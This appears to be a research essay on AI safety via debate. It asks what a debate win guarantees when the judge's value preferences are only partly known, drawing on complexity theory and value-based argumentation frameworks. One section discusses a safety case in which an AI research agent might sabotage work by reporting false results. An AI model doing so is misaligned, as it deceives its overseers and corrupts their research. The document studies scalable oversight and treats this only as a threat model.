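# Soundness Guarantees for Debate When the Judge's Preferences Are Uncertain

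## Debate, its guarantees, and what is not known about the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a model that imitates one, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that a judge can follow an argument she could not have produced, as a jury can weigh medical evidence without medical training. Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

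Most theory about debate is about whether the winner told the truth, which suits questions that have a correct answer. Many other questions depend partly on the judge's preferences, which are rarely recorded in full. If the people relying on a debate know only some of those preferences, a win could mean that the actual judge would endorse the claim, that every judge who fits the record would, or only that at least one such judge would. Two bodies of theory help determine which of these a win means. Formal argumentation studies which arguments survive when arguments attack one another, and the complexity theory of debate studies what a limited judge can learn from powerful debaters. No published theorem appears to connect the two, so any conclusion drawn from one about the other is an inference.

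### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer, though they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater plays to maximise its chance of winning. The judge works from a simple instruction, such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, the debate is optional. The system can stop after stating its answer, because training should have taught it to give answers that would survive a challenge.

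Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

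The full case for an answer is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single branch of it. Strong players steer towards the branch where the opponent is weakest, so an answer's survival on one branch is some evidence that it would survive on the others. This reasoning depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether that holds for a given judge and kind of question is an empirical matter.

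The paper's one experiment tested debate on a task where truth was easy to define. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, committed to different labels, and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the classifier's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2% and the honest debater's win rate was 85.2%.

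Unlike the label of a digit, the best holiday destination has no answer that everyone accepts. Irving and colleagues note that perfect play finds the best destination if the judge can rank pairs of destinations, so "best" means best by the judge's own ranking. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a longer version of the same debate, in which one side objects that Bali is far too hot and the other answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." This reply is a claim about the judge, and a debater can rely on it only by knowing what the judge prefers.

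### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, so that they can apply complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It represents whatever a judge can do reasonably quickly. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

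If H answers questions unaided, it can settle the problems in the class known as P. If an AI system proposes a solution x and H only has to check it, the reach extends to NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to verify, like a completed Sudoku grid. Now add an opponent who looks for a flaw, y. Alice wins exactly when she has a proposal that survives every objection:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

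Here q is the question and an output of 1 is a verdict for Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply" to the formula, which lets debate solve harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem.

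Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle such a large question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some number so large that the judge can't check every candidate. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers of n binary digits there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the dispute takes only about n halvings, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check one number.

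Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". Real debaters do not play perfectly, and the theory models judges as "limited but free of error". The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves that problem. The judge is therefore chosen to fit the problem. A real overseer already has her own criteria, and optimal play settles whichever set of claims those criteria pick out. A different H picks out a different set, so if nobody knows exactly which H is judging, the exact question the debate is answering is also unknown. The 2018 paper does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the order of the quantifiers in the theorem.

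### Soundness and completeness

A debate protocol is sound for some property if a debater can win only for claims that have that property. It is complete if a debater can win for every claim that has the property. Theorists want both because a protocol under which nobody ever wins is sound but useless.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines completeness and soundness in terms of probabilities. Alice argues that an input x belongs to a set L, and Bob argues that it does not. A verifier reads the debate and can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions and represents human judgement. The protocol prescribes an honest strategy for each side.

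- Completeness c: if x is in L and Alice follows her prescribed strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness s: if x is not in L and Bob follows his, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

The prescribed strategies must run within a time limit, while a cheating opponent has unlimited time. If c = 1 and s = 0, the verdict is never wrong. Otherwise, a constant gap between c and s is enough, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap.

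The definition does not specify L. For counts of primes, L is the set of true counts. For "Where should I go on holiday?" someone has to choose what belongs in L, and it is easy to do so without noticing. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) measure how far an answer is from the truth, and call a debate truth-promoting when optimal play always ends at distance zero. For the question of which restaurant to visit, they suggest that this distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. They also propose treating the judge as a parameter of the game. Changing the judge may change which arguments are legal, when the debate stops and who gets the reward, but it does not change the measure of truth.

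That model is sensible when the diner and the judge are different people, because the diner's tastes are then a fact about the world that the judge can get wrong. It stops working when the judge is the diner, since changing the judge then also changes what counts as true.

### Noise, systematic error and preference

There are several reasons why a judge's verdict may be hard to predict, and they need different remedies.

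One source of uncertainty about the judge is noise. The same person may judge the same transcript differently on two days because she is tired on one of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) represents this by letting the judge map each question to a probability distribution over answers. If the judge is asked often enough, random errors should cancel over a long course of training.

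Asking a judge the same question repeatedly does not remove systematic error. A judge who is convinced that no passport service is faster than six weeks will rule against Bali every time. Psychologists have documented many such biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight. Irving proposes assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming anyone knows which ones, and then looking for protocols whose results hold despite that many errors. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no ground truth to compare with the human answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time sometimes get more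 accurate answers, which helps somewhat in estimating ε.

Suppose two travellers agree on every fact, including the temperature in Bali, the fare and the length of the flight, but only one of them would put up with a long flight for warm weather. They consistently reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript, and neither is mistaken. A larger team of experts could not settle the disagreement, because it does not depend on any undiscovered fact about holidays. Being uncertain about a judge's preferences means not knowing which of these travellers is the judge, and this is the uncertainty that matters for the guarantees that follow.

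Such disagreement may well remain after every correction. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree about which actions are good even at reflective equilibrium, the point a person would reach with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no remaining biases. Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers will object that one party in the moral version of the travellers' dispute is simply wrong. Irving and Askell leave that question open and note that such a standard is not yet available as a target for AI training. Whether or not correct answers exist, a debate protocol has to rely on its judges.

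Error and preference are harder to separate in a real person than in the definition. A traveller may rank low fares first only because she has misread her bank balance. Irving and Askell make the related point that values are entangled with so many facts that nobody modelling them can cleanly separate the two. An observer also can't tell from a steady run of verdicts for Alaska alone whether the judge holds a false belief about passports or hates long flights.

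### Three guarantees

Suppose there is a record of some of the judge's preferences. It might establish that she ranks warm weather above low cost but leave other comparisons open. An admissible judge is any judge with a complete ranking of the relevant values that agrees with the record. J is the set of admissible judges, and j\* is the judge who actually presides. Argumentation theory specifies exactly how a ranking of values determines which arguments stand, but the definitions require only that each judge either accepts a claim or does not after considering every relevant argument. If "accepts" meant only "ruled for it at the end of one debate", any claim that won a debate would count as accepted by definition.

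A protocol can then offer three different things:

- Some-judge guarantee: if a debater can win for a claim, at least one judge in J accepts it. (∃j ∈ J: j accepts)
- Every-judge guarantee: if a debater can win for a claim, all the judges in J accept it. (∀j ∈ J: j accepts)
- Actual-judge guarantee: if a debater can win for a claim, j\* accepts it.

Each is a soundness property as already defined, with a different set of claims in place of L. The labels combine ideas from the two literatures and do not appear together in this form in either one.

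An example shows how the three guarantees differ. Suppose a traveller values warmth, low cost and a short journey. Knowing that she ranks warmth above cost leaves three of the six possible rankings: warmth, cost, journey; warmth, journey, cost; and journey, warmth, cost. Suppose also that a judge accepts Bali exactly when she ranks warmth first. Then two of the three admissible judges accept Bali and one refuses, so Bali can win under a some-judge guarantee but not under an every-judge guarantee. Whether the traveller herself would accept Bali depends on whether she ranks warmth above a short journey, which nobody has recorded. Once somebody asks her, the remaining admissible judges all agree about Bali, and the three guarantees are equivalent for this claim. In general, the less anyone has recorded about the judge, the larger J becomes and the more the some-judge and every-judge guarantees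 differ.

If j\* belongs to J, an every-judge guarantee implies an actual-judge guarantee, because j\* accepts whatever every judge in J accepts. An actual-judge guarantee in turn implies a some-judge guarantee, because when j\* accepts something, at least one judge in J accepts it.

Without that proviso both steps fail. Suppose the record is wrong and the traveller ranks low cost above warmth. All three admissible judges would accept the claim that warmth should decide between a warm, expensive place and a cool, cheap one, but she would reject it. She would accept the opposite claim, which all three reject. Even without a clerical mistake, the record can be wrong because the judge has changed her mind or because it was drawn from a different group of people. A judge may also have no coherent ranking. If the judge is a majority vote of three people, the majority can prefer warmth to low cost,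 low cost to a short journey, and a short journey to warmth, and no ranking fits all three preferences. If the record contains such a cycle, J is empty. All admissible judges then accept every claim, simply because there are no such judges, and the every-judge guarantee becomes worthless.

Completeness works in the opposite direction. If a debater can win for any claim that at least one admissible judge accepts, then a debater can also win for any claim that j\* accepts, and for any claim that they all accept. A protocol can be both complete for acceptance by some judge and sound for acceptance by every judge only if the admissible judges never disagree, in which case the uncertainty about their preferences makes no difference. This is because, if even one admissible judge accepts a claim, completeness implies that a debater can win for it, and soundness then implies that all of them accept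 it.

Which guarantee someone should want depends on what happens after a debater wins. Irving and Askell suggest that when an AI system recognises that a question hinges on disagreement between people, it can choose an action that is reasonable regardless of the disagreement, or return the matter to human deliberation. The first option is close to an every-judge guarantee, and the second is the fallback when no claim can meet that guarantee. Irving and Askell assume that inaction is usually safe, but they note exceptions such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right.

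The 2018 paper had already come close to this idea in its discussion of ignorance. Alice may argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To beat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that is not offset by any advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable to it. In terms of admissible judges, Bob has to show roughly that Bali wins however the open comparisons are resolved.

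### Why the 2025 safety case leaves values out

Anyone relying on debate has to decide how to handle such questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) excludes them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, which the sketch defines as giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.

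The sketch restricts the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and excludes questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements", without specifying which notion. It gives two examples of permitted questions. The first is to find a suitable rule for caching context in software that lets a model operate a computer. The second is to find a way to make each specialised part of a model handle a single concept, with the result scored by how well switching a part off removes what the model had learned. The sketch gives 5 to 15 days as the expected time for a person to complete such a task.

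In Buhl and colleagues' account, value judgements are a problem because people make mistakes about them. They limit the domain to questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias, and they list this restriction among the reasons for thinking that a few bad outputs could do little damage. Later they add that moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research, although cognitive biases and reasoning failures will remain, and that getting good human input will be among the hardest parts of the whole case.

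The exclusion has a deeper reason, which the sketch does not give. The sketch's argument depends on an error rate, and it defines correct output by reference to an imaginary computation that expands every branch of the argument and uses simulated human judges to decide each one. The authors hypothesise that this computation would produce correct answers within their chosen domain. For a question of preference, however, its answer depends on which admissible judge decides the ends of the branches, so the error rate is not well defined until someone specifies whose ranking counts. Better judges would reduce bias but would not settle whose ranking to use.

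One comment on the forum version that UK AISI published treats the two problems as separate. It distinguishes questions whose ground truth takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no ground truth, places ethics in the second group, and considers how to deliberate about that group orthogonal to getting debate to work in the technical sense. That separation is reasonable if questions arrive already sorted. But the same deployment includes a copy of the system that helps researchers prioritise research directions, and choosing between a modest but safe line of work and a risky one with a larger payoff depends partly on what the laboratory wants. Choosing a "suitable" caching rule also depends on preferences, because it involves trading speed against memory.

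Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) have since argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research is full of "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They too describe the difficulty as judges making errors. But when a task lacks clear criteria, two competent judges can also apply different criteria and each be right by their own. A rule that admits questions by subject matter will admit such tasks.

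## How a value ordering decides which arguments stand

Two judges can apply different criteria and each be right by her own only if some rule leads from a judge's criteria to her verdict. Formal argumentation supplies such a rule. The original version does not include values, but a later version adds them and uses the judge's ranking of them to determine which attacks between arguments succeed.

### Attack and defence

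Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, built the original version around an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." His opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker accuses the other's government of blocking negotiations by not recognising his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, so each argument attacks the other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. Nobody answers this argument, so it stands, and it also defends his original complaint by defeating the only reply to it.

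Dung's argumentation framework leaves out the content of the arguments and keeps only the pattern of attacks. Four definitions then do the work:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A self-defending set is a conflict-free set that defends all its own members. (Dung's word for this is "admissible".)
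- A preferred extension is a self-defending set that no larger self-defending set contains.

The quarrel has one preferred extension, which consists of the first speaker's two arguments. Every framework has at least one, because the empty set is trivially self-defending and any self-defending set can be enlarged into a preferred extension. A framework may also have several. Dung's example is a pair of arguments about Richard Nixon, one that he is presumably not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and the other that he presumably is one because he is a Quaker. The two arguments attack each other, so each forms a preferred extension by itself, and the framework gives no basis for choosing between them.

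### Adding values

When two arguments about what to do conflict, the reason for choosing between them may be a value. Bench-Capon proposed this in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), using a dispute about income tax as an example. One person wants to raise the tax to promote equality, and another wants to keep it low to reward enterprise. Their arguments conflict, but neither person has to withdraw anything. The first can agree that rewarding enterprise is right, though not at the expense of equality.

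Bench-Capon therefore gives every argument exactly one value, the one that accepting it would promote or protect. An attack then succeeds unless the judge ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker:

x defeats y ⇔ x attacks y, and not (value of y ≻ value of x)

Here ≻ means "ranks higher for this judge". An attack succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the judge ranks neither value above the other. The rest of Dung's theory carries over with "successfully attacks" in place of "attacks". Researchers call a value ordering an "audience", a term from the philosopher Chaim Perelman, who held that an argument's acceptability depends on whom it addresses.

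If factual arguments were treated like any others, a judge could dismiss an awkward fact by ranking some other value above it. To prevent this wishful thinking, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2021 survey, *Value-based Argumentation*, assigns factual arguments the value "truth" and requires everyone to rank truth first. Judges may still disagree about how to rank the other values.

Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, state that if no cycle of attacks lies within a single value, a judge with a complete ordering of the values has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. Under this condition, every cycle contains at least two values. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with the lowest of those values attacks an argument with a higher one, and that attack fails. This breaks every cycle, so some arguments have no successful attackers. The judge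 accepts those, rejects the arguments they defeat, and repeats the process on what is left. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

The condition matters because ranking values cannot settle a cycle of attacks between arguments that promote the same value. Bench-Capon calls such a cycle a paradox if its length is odd and a dilemma if it is even. Bench-Capon and colleagues regard it as a sign of a badly formulated framework, and they do not think the condition restricts much. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon's analysis of road safety contains such a cycle. Installing speed cameras and educating drivers are rival ways to save lives, so the arguments for them attack each other and promote the same value. When a judge's ranking leaves both standing, Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education because it does not require overriding an objection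 about privacy. That is a sensible tie-breaker, but it isn't part of the definition of a preferred extension. Debates between two proposals with the same aim are common, and even a complete ordering of values may not determine a unique verdict in them.

### Six judges and a hospital ward

A small example shows the rule at work. A hospital is deciding whether to put cameras in a ward, and three values are at stake: health (H), privacy (P) and money (M). There are five arguments:

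- a (H): fit ward cameras to catch falls.
- b (P): do not record patients.
- c (M): without recording, the ward needs night staff it cannot afford.
- d (M): hire night staff.
- e (M): sell the recordings.

Argument b attacks a and e, and argument c attacks b and d. Three values again give six possible judges.

| Ranking, highest first | Attacks that fail | Arguments the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
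| H, P, M | b on a; c on b | a, b, c |
| H, M, P | b on a; b on e | a, c, e |
| P, H, M | c on b | b, c |
| P, M, H | c on b | b, c |
| M, H, P | b on a; b on e | a, c, e |
| M, P, H | b on e | a, c, e |

All six judges accept c, because nothing attacks it. None of them accepts d, because c attacks it and both promote money, so no ranking can protect it. Only the three judges who rank privacy above money accept b, and only the other three accept e.

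Four judges accept a, but for different reasons. Three of them rank health above privacy, so they can dismiss b's attack. The fourth ranks money first, then privacy, then health, and she accepts the cameras only because c defeats b, the privacy argument. If somebody answered c by finding money for night staff, she would reject the cameras, but the other three would still accept them.

### Three classes of argument

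When the record leaves several judges admissible, an argument belongs to one or more of these classes:

- Subjectively acceptable: at least one admissible judge accepts it.
- Objectively acceptable: every admissible judge accepts it.
- Indefensible: no admissible judge accepts it.

Bench-Capon and colleagues describe subjectively acceptable arguments as those that "some but not all" judges accept, but the decision problem they then study is only whether at least one judge accepts an argument. The inclusive reading is more useful for debate because it makes every objectively acceptable argument subjectively acceptable too.

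With nothing on record about the ward's judge, c is objectively acceptable, d is indefensible, and a, b and e are only subjectively acceptable. If the record shows that she ranks health above privacy, three possible judges remain, and they all accept a. If it shows instead that she ranks privacy above money, the three remaining judges all accept b and reject e, but they disagree about a. If it shows that she ranks money above privacy, the remaining judges agree about all five arguments, even though her ranking of health is still unknown. An incomplete record can therefore settle a dispute. Checking this by listing every possible judge soon becomes impractical, because ten values have more than 3.6 million orderings.

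A debate with a some-judge guarantee can be won only with subjectively acceptable arguments, and one with an every-judge guarantee only with objectively acceptable ones. This is an inference, and it assumes that a claim counts as accepted when the judge accepts an argument for it.

Two arguments can each be subjectively acceptable even if no judge accepts both. For example, three judges accept b and three others accept e, so a hospital that relied on any argument accepted by at least one judge could end up promising not to record patients while selling the recordings. One judge does accept both a and b, the one who ranks health first and money last. Objectively acceptable arguments don't raise this problem, because every judge accepts all of them.

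All three classes also depend on which arguments anyone has thought of. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a puzzle from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, so he enters Carla's house while she is out and takes some of hers. One argument in his defense is that his life was at stake. Another, based on property, is that he must compensate Carla for what he took. A third is that nobody should die because he is too poor to pay.

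Suppose Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need the insulin. A judge who ranks life above property then excuses Hal from paying for it, while a judge with the opposite ranking does not. Now suppose Carla is also diabetic. This adds an argument that Hal has endangered her life, and both judges now conclude that he must replace the insulin. For the judge who ranks life first, the danger to Carla defeats Hal's defence. The principle that nobody may save his own life by endangering another's therefore stands, and it defeats the plea of poverty. Adding an argument about life has made a conclusion drawn from property objectively acceptable. Another argument could undo this just as easily, so a guarantee that holds for every judge covers only the arguments in the framework.

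### Why an undecided judge is not a set of decided judges

Evaluating the framework once with the partial ordering can give an answer that is wrong for every admissible judge, so it cannot reliably replace listing the judges. The single evaluation is possible because the definition of defeat already covers missing preferences, by letting attacks succeed wherever the record has no ranking.

This example has two values, A and B, and five arguments. Arguments x, z and u promote A, while y and w promote B. Both y and z attack x, u attacks y, and w attacks z. The record in this example contains no ranking of A and B.

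Evaluated directly, every attack succeeds. Nothing attacks u or w, so they stand. They defeat y and z, which leaves x without a surviving attacker, and x stands too. A decided judge reasons differently:

- If she ranks A above B, w's attack on z fails. Then z stands, and it defeats x because both promote A.
- If she ranks B above A, u's attack on y fails. Then y stands, and it defeats x because B outranks A.

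Neither of the two possible judges accepts x, so it is indefensible, although the direct evaluation accepts it. Bench-Capon and colleagues use a framework of this kind to prove that an argument accepted without values may not be accepted by any judge with a complete ordering.

For example, let A be health and B privacy, and let x again be the proposal to fit cameras. Argument y against x is that the cameras would film patients undressing. The reply to y is u, that many falls happen at this point, so somebody has to be watching. Argument z against x is that cameras draw staff away from the bedside, where they prevent falls. The reply to z is w, that patients deserve not to have staff hovering over them all night. The direct evaluation goes wrong because it lets health override a privacy objection in one place and privacy override a health objection in the other, while a judge who ranks the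 two values can allow only one of these.

Using Dung's more cautious "grounded" extension, which he defines for sceptical reasoners, does not help. This extension starts with the unattacked arguments and adds only what they defend, step by step. It also contains x, because u and w are unattacked and together defend x.

The reverse mistake is also possible. Let p (A) attack q (A), q attack r (B), and r attack p. If every attack succeeds, the three arguments form an odd cycle and the only self-defending set is the empty set. But a judge who ranks A above B accepts p and r, and a judge who ranks B above A accepts q and r. Both accept r, so it is objectively acceptable, but the direct evaluation excludes it. Bench-Capon showed in 2002 that in any cycle of three arguments with two values, the argument whose value differs from the other two is objectively acceptable.

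For debate, "no recorded preference" and "no preference" are therefore different inputs. A protocol that treats gaps in the record as ties can certify a claim that no admissible judge accepts, so it lacks even a some-judge guarantee. It can also reject a claim that every admissible judge accepts. These conclusions about protocols are again inferences.

The actual judge may truly have no preference between A and B. On Bench-Capon's definition she then accepts x, and the direct evaluation describes her correctly. But she is not one of the admissible judges, so a guarantee about them need not hold for her. For example, she would reject r, though every admissible judge accepts it. A person might not stay so consistently undecided after noticing how she had defended x. Bench-Capon and colleagues follow the philosopher John Searle in thinking that people often form preferences while they reason,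 so they study dialogues that build a value ordering along the way.

### One value per argument

The most obvious objection to the framework is that real arguments rarely promote just one value. Ward cameras, for example, might protect health and also save money on injury claims. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) addresses this by extending the theory so that one argument can promote several values.

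Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign one value to each argument and split the case for an action into several arguments. In their road-safety example, the government can make two separate arguments for speed cameras: they save lives, and they make drivers obey the limit. An objection about privacy and freedom attacks both. A judge who ranks life above freedom and freedom above compliance accepts the first argument but not the second. This result is more informative than a simple verdict for cameras because it shows which reason justified them.

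However, splitting an argument keeps its reasons from being counted together. Suppose a judge thinks freedom matters more than either saving a few lives or compliance, but less than the two together. Each argument for cameras then faces the objection separately and loses. A ranking cannot add reasons together, so no admissible judge can represent her. Weights might help. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek (2024), in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, attach values and weights to the basic statements from which people build arguments. Each person's values then filter the statements she can use, so people with different values start with different arguments, not just different rankings of the same ones.

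The labels are also open to dispute. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* (van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues) points out that people can hold the same value and disagree about what it consists of. Two judges may both put privacy first and still differ over whether a camera that records only outlines invades it. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a way to model arguments about which values an outcome promotes or demotes, which makes the label part of the dispute.

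In the ward example, relabelling one argument would change the result. Argument c is about what the hospital cannot afford, and it carries the value money. Someone could reasonably call it a plain fact about the budget and label it truth. Every judge would then have to let c defeat b and would accept a, c and e, and the ban on recording would go from three supporters to none. No uncertainty about rankings would remain, but only because somebody chose a label before considering any ranking. Whoever assigns the labels therefore has a good deal of power over what a debate can establish.

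### When a judge accepts both sides

Another objection is that the judge who ranks health, then privacy, then money accepts both "fit ward cameras" and "do not record patients", although she cannot act on both. Deleting failed attacks can lead a judge to accept conflicting arguments. *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (Amgoud and Cayrol, 1998) uses the same rule with preferences between arguments instead of values. In one of its examples, argument A attacks B and B attacks C, but B ranks above A and C ranks above B. The rule deletes both attacks, so all three arguments stand together.

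Bench-Capon and colleagues defend the result by saying that people recognise reasoning of the form "even though y, I will accept x". The judge in the ward still regards privacy as a reason against the cameras, but she thinks health is a better reason for them. To decide what she should do, they pick out the "effective" arguments, which are the accepted arguments that have no failed attacks. For this judge, b is not effective because its attack on a fails, so she fits the cameras. She still refuses to sell the recordings, because b defeats e.

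The reply is convincing, but it makes "accepts" ambiguous. Three judges accept b as a consideration, but only the two of them who rank privacy first would act on it. All six accept c, but it is effective only for the three who rank money above privacy, since only they would act on it. So a guarantee that every judge accepts an argument does not imply that every judge would act on it. Someone who intends to act on a win needs a guarantee about effective arguments, which is stronger than what the standard classes require.

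Other theorists avoid joint acceptance by changing what happens when a lower-ranked argument attacks a higher-ranked one. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, observe that existing approaches either ignore such an attack or reverse it, and they propose ignoring the preference instead. Bernreiter, Dvořák and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View*, compare four rules:

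- Delete the attack, as Bench-Capon does.
- Reverse it, so that the higher-ranked argument attacks the lower-ranked one.
- Delete it only if the two arguments attack each other, and otherwise let it stand.
- Keep it and add an attack in the opposite direction, unless the arguments already attack each other, in which case delete only the lower-ranked argument's attack.

Applying these rules to the ward gives the following preferred extensions.

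| Ranking | Delete | Reverse | Delete only if mutual | Keep and add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, P, M | a, b, c | a, c, e | a, c, e | a, c, e or b, d |
| P first | b, c | b, d | a, c, e | a, c, e or b, d |
| M above P | a, c, e | a, c, e | a, c, e | a, c, e |

Reversal stops any judge from accepting both a and b. But for the judge who ranks health, then privacy, then money, the health argument now defeats the privacy argument entirely. Nothing else opposes selling the recordings, so she accepts that too, even though she ranks privacy above money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticise reversal for failing to distinguish a defeated argument from one a judge must acknowledge without following. However, reversal also lets the judges who put privacy first hire the night staff, which one might expect if c expresses a reluctance to spend and not a fact about the budget.

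No two arguments in the ward example attack each other, so the rule that deletes only mutual attacks never deletes any. All six judges then agree, but only because their values no longer affect the result. If the rule instead keeps the attack and adds its reverse, the three judges who rank privacy above money each have two preferred extensions. A complete ordering then no longer fixes a verdict, so learning the judge's full ranking would not remove the uncertainty.

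Deletion seems the most defensible of these rules for debates about values, provided that nobody mistakes acceptance for a decision to act, because it lets an overridden reason still count against other proposals. Bench-Capon and colleagues also prove their results about dialogues for this rule. None of the rules is best for every purpose, however, and a soundness claim must specify which one it uses. When nothing is on record about the ward's judge, for example, c is objectively acceptable under deletion but not under reversal.

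A more radical alternative treats preferences as arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a framework by Sanjay Modgil in which an argument can attack an attack. "Health matters more than privacy" attacks every attack by a privacy argument on a health argument, and "privacy matters more than health" attacks every attack in the other direction. The two preference arguments also attack each other. In the holiday debate, the reply "You prefer too hot to too cold" is an attack on an attack, because it disputes the force of an objection but not its content.

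This arrangement handles the undecided judge better than direct evaluation does. When A and B are unranked, the two preference arguments cannot both be accepted, and the framework has two preferred extensions, one for each ranking. Defending x against both objections would require both preference arguments, so x appears in neither extension.

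## A dialogue that a debater wins only by naming a consistent value ordering

Given a judge's value ordering, the definitions so far determine which arguments she accepts. Bench-Capon and colleagues also define a dialogue that works in the other direction. A proponent starts with the arguments they want to keep, and an opponent's objections force them to state the preferences that make those arguments defensible. Bench-Capon and colleagues claim that this dialogue is sound and complete, which makes it the closest thing in formal argumentation to a guarantee for debates before a judge with unknown preferences. But the soundness result covers fewer judges than it seems to, and the completeness result has a counterexample.

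### Dialogue games without values

In a dialogue game, the proponent presents an argument and the opponent tries to show that it is indefensible. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, calls such a game sound and complete if the proponent can win it for exactly those arguments that meet a chosen definition of acceptability. Here, an argument is acceptable if it belongs to at least one preferred extension or, equivalently, to a self-defending set.

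One such game is the two-party immediate response dispute, in which the players normally answer each other's latest argument. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* illustrates it with a claim X that has two attackers, Y and Z. U and V both attack Y, W attacks Z, and V and W attack each other. The opponent plays Y and the proponent answers with V. The opponent then backs up and plays Z against X. The proponent needs W to answer Z, but W conflicts with V, so the proponent has to retract everything except X and start again. This time the proponent answers Y with U and Z with W, and wins with the self-defending set X, U and W. The opponent still need not believe X, because U, V and Z form another preferred extension that excludes it.

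Caminada's own version resembles a cross-examination. The proponent claims to hold a reasonable position that includes some argument. The opponent picks an argument that attacks anything the proponent has accepted and asks why the proponent rejects it. The proponent must answer by naming an argument that attacks it. The opponent may return to any earlier claim but may not repeat a question. The proponent loses if they have no answer or if they both accept and reject the same argument.

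The game is sound because, when the opponent runs out of questions, every attacker of the proponent's arguments has an answer among those arguments, so those arguments form a self-defending set. It is also complete because, if the claim belongs to some self-defending set, the proponent can win by playing only members of that set, whatever the opponent asks.

A single discussion won by the proponent is therefore enough to establish the claim, even if the opponent played badly. Soto, Cohen and colleagues, in *A Principle-based Framework for Analyzing Dialogue Game-based Semantics*, study games without this property, in which a verdict requires exploring every permitted line of play. An argument in these games counts as undefeated only if every reply to it is defeated, so one victory may show only that the opponent missed the right objection.

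### Stating what the proponent wants

Bench-Capon and colleagues divide the arguments into three groups before the dialogue starts. The proponent must keep the desired arguments, may use the optional ones, and may not use the rejected ones. A politician writing a manifesto, for instance, might desire the arguments for the party's main aims, reject every argument for raising taxes, and use any others that help. In a legal case, the desired group would include the arguments a party needs to win and any precedents that everyone must accept.

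A position consists of all the desired arguments and possibly some optional ones, and it must be self-defending under at least one value ordering. Each optional argument must help defend a desired one, directly or through a chain of attacks, so the proponent cannot add irrelevant arguments.

The dialogue also requires a stricter kind of attack:

x definitely attacks y ⇔ x attacks y, and (value of x = value of y, or value of x ≻ value of y)

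A definite attack doesn't depend on a gap in the ranking, so no preference that anyone consistently adds later can undo it.

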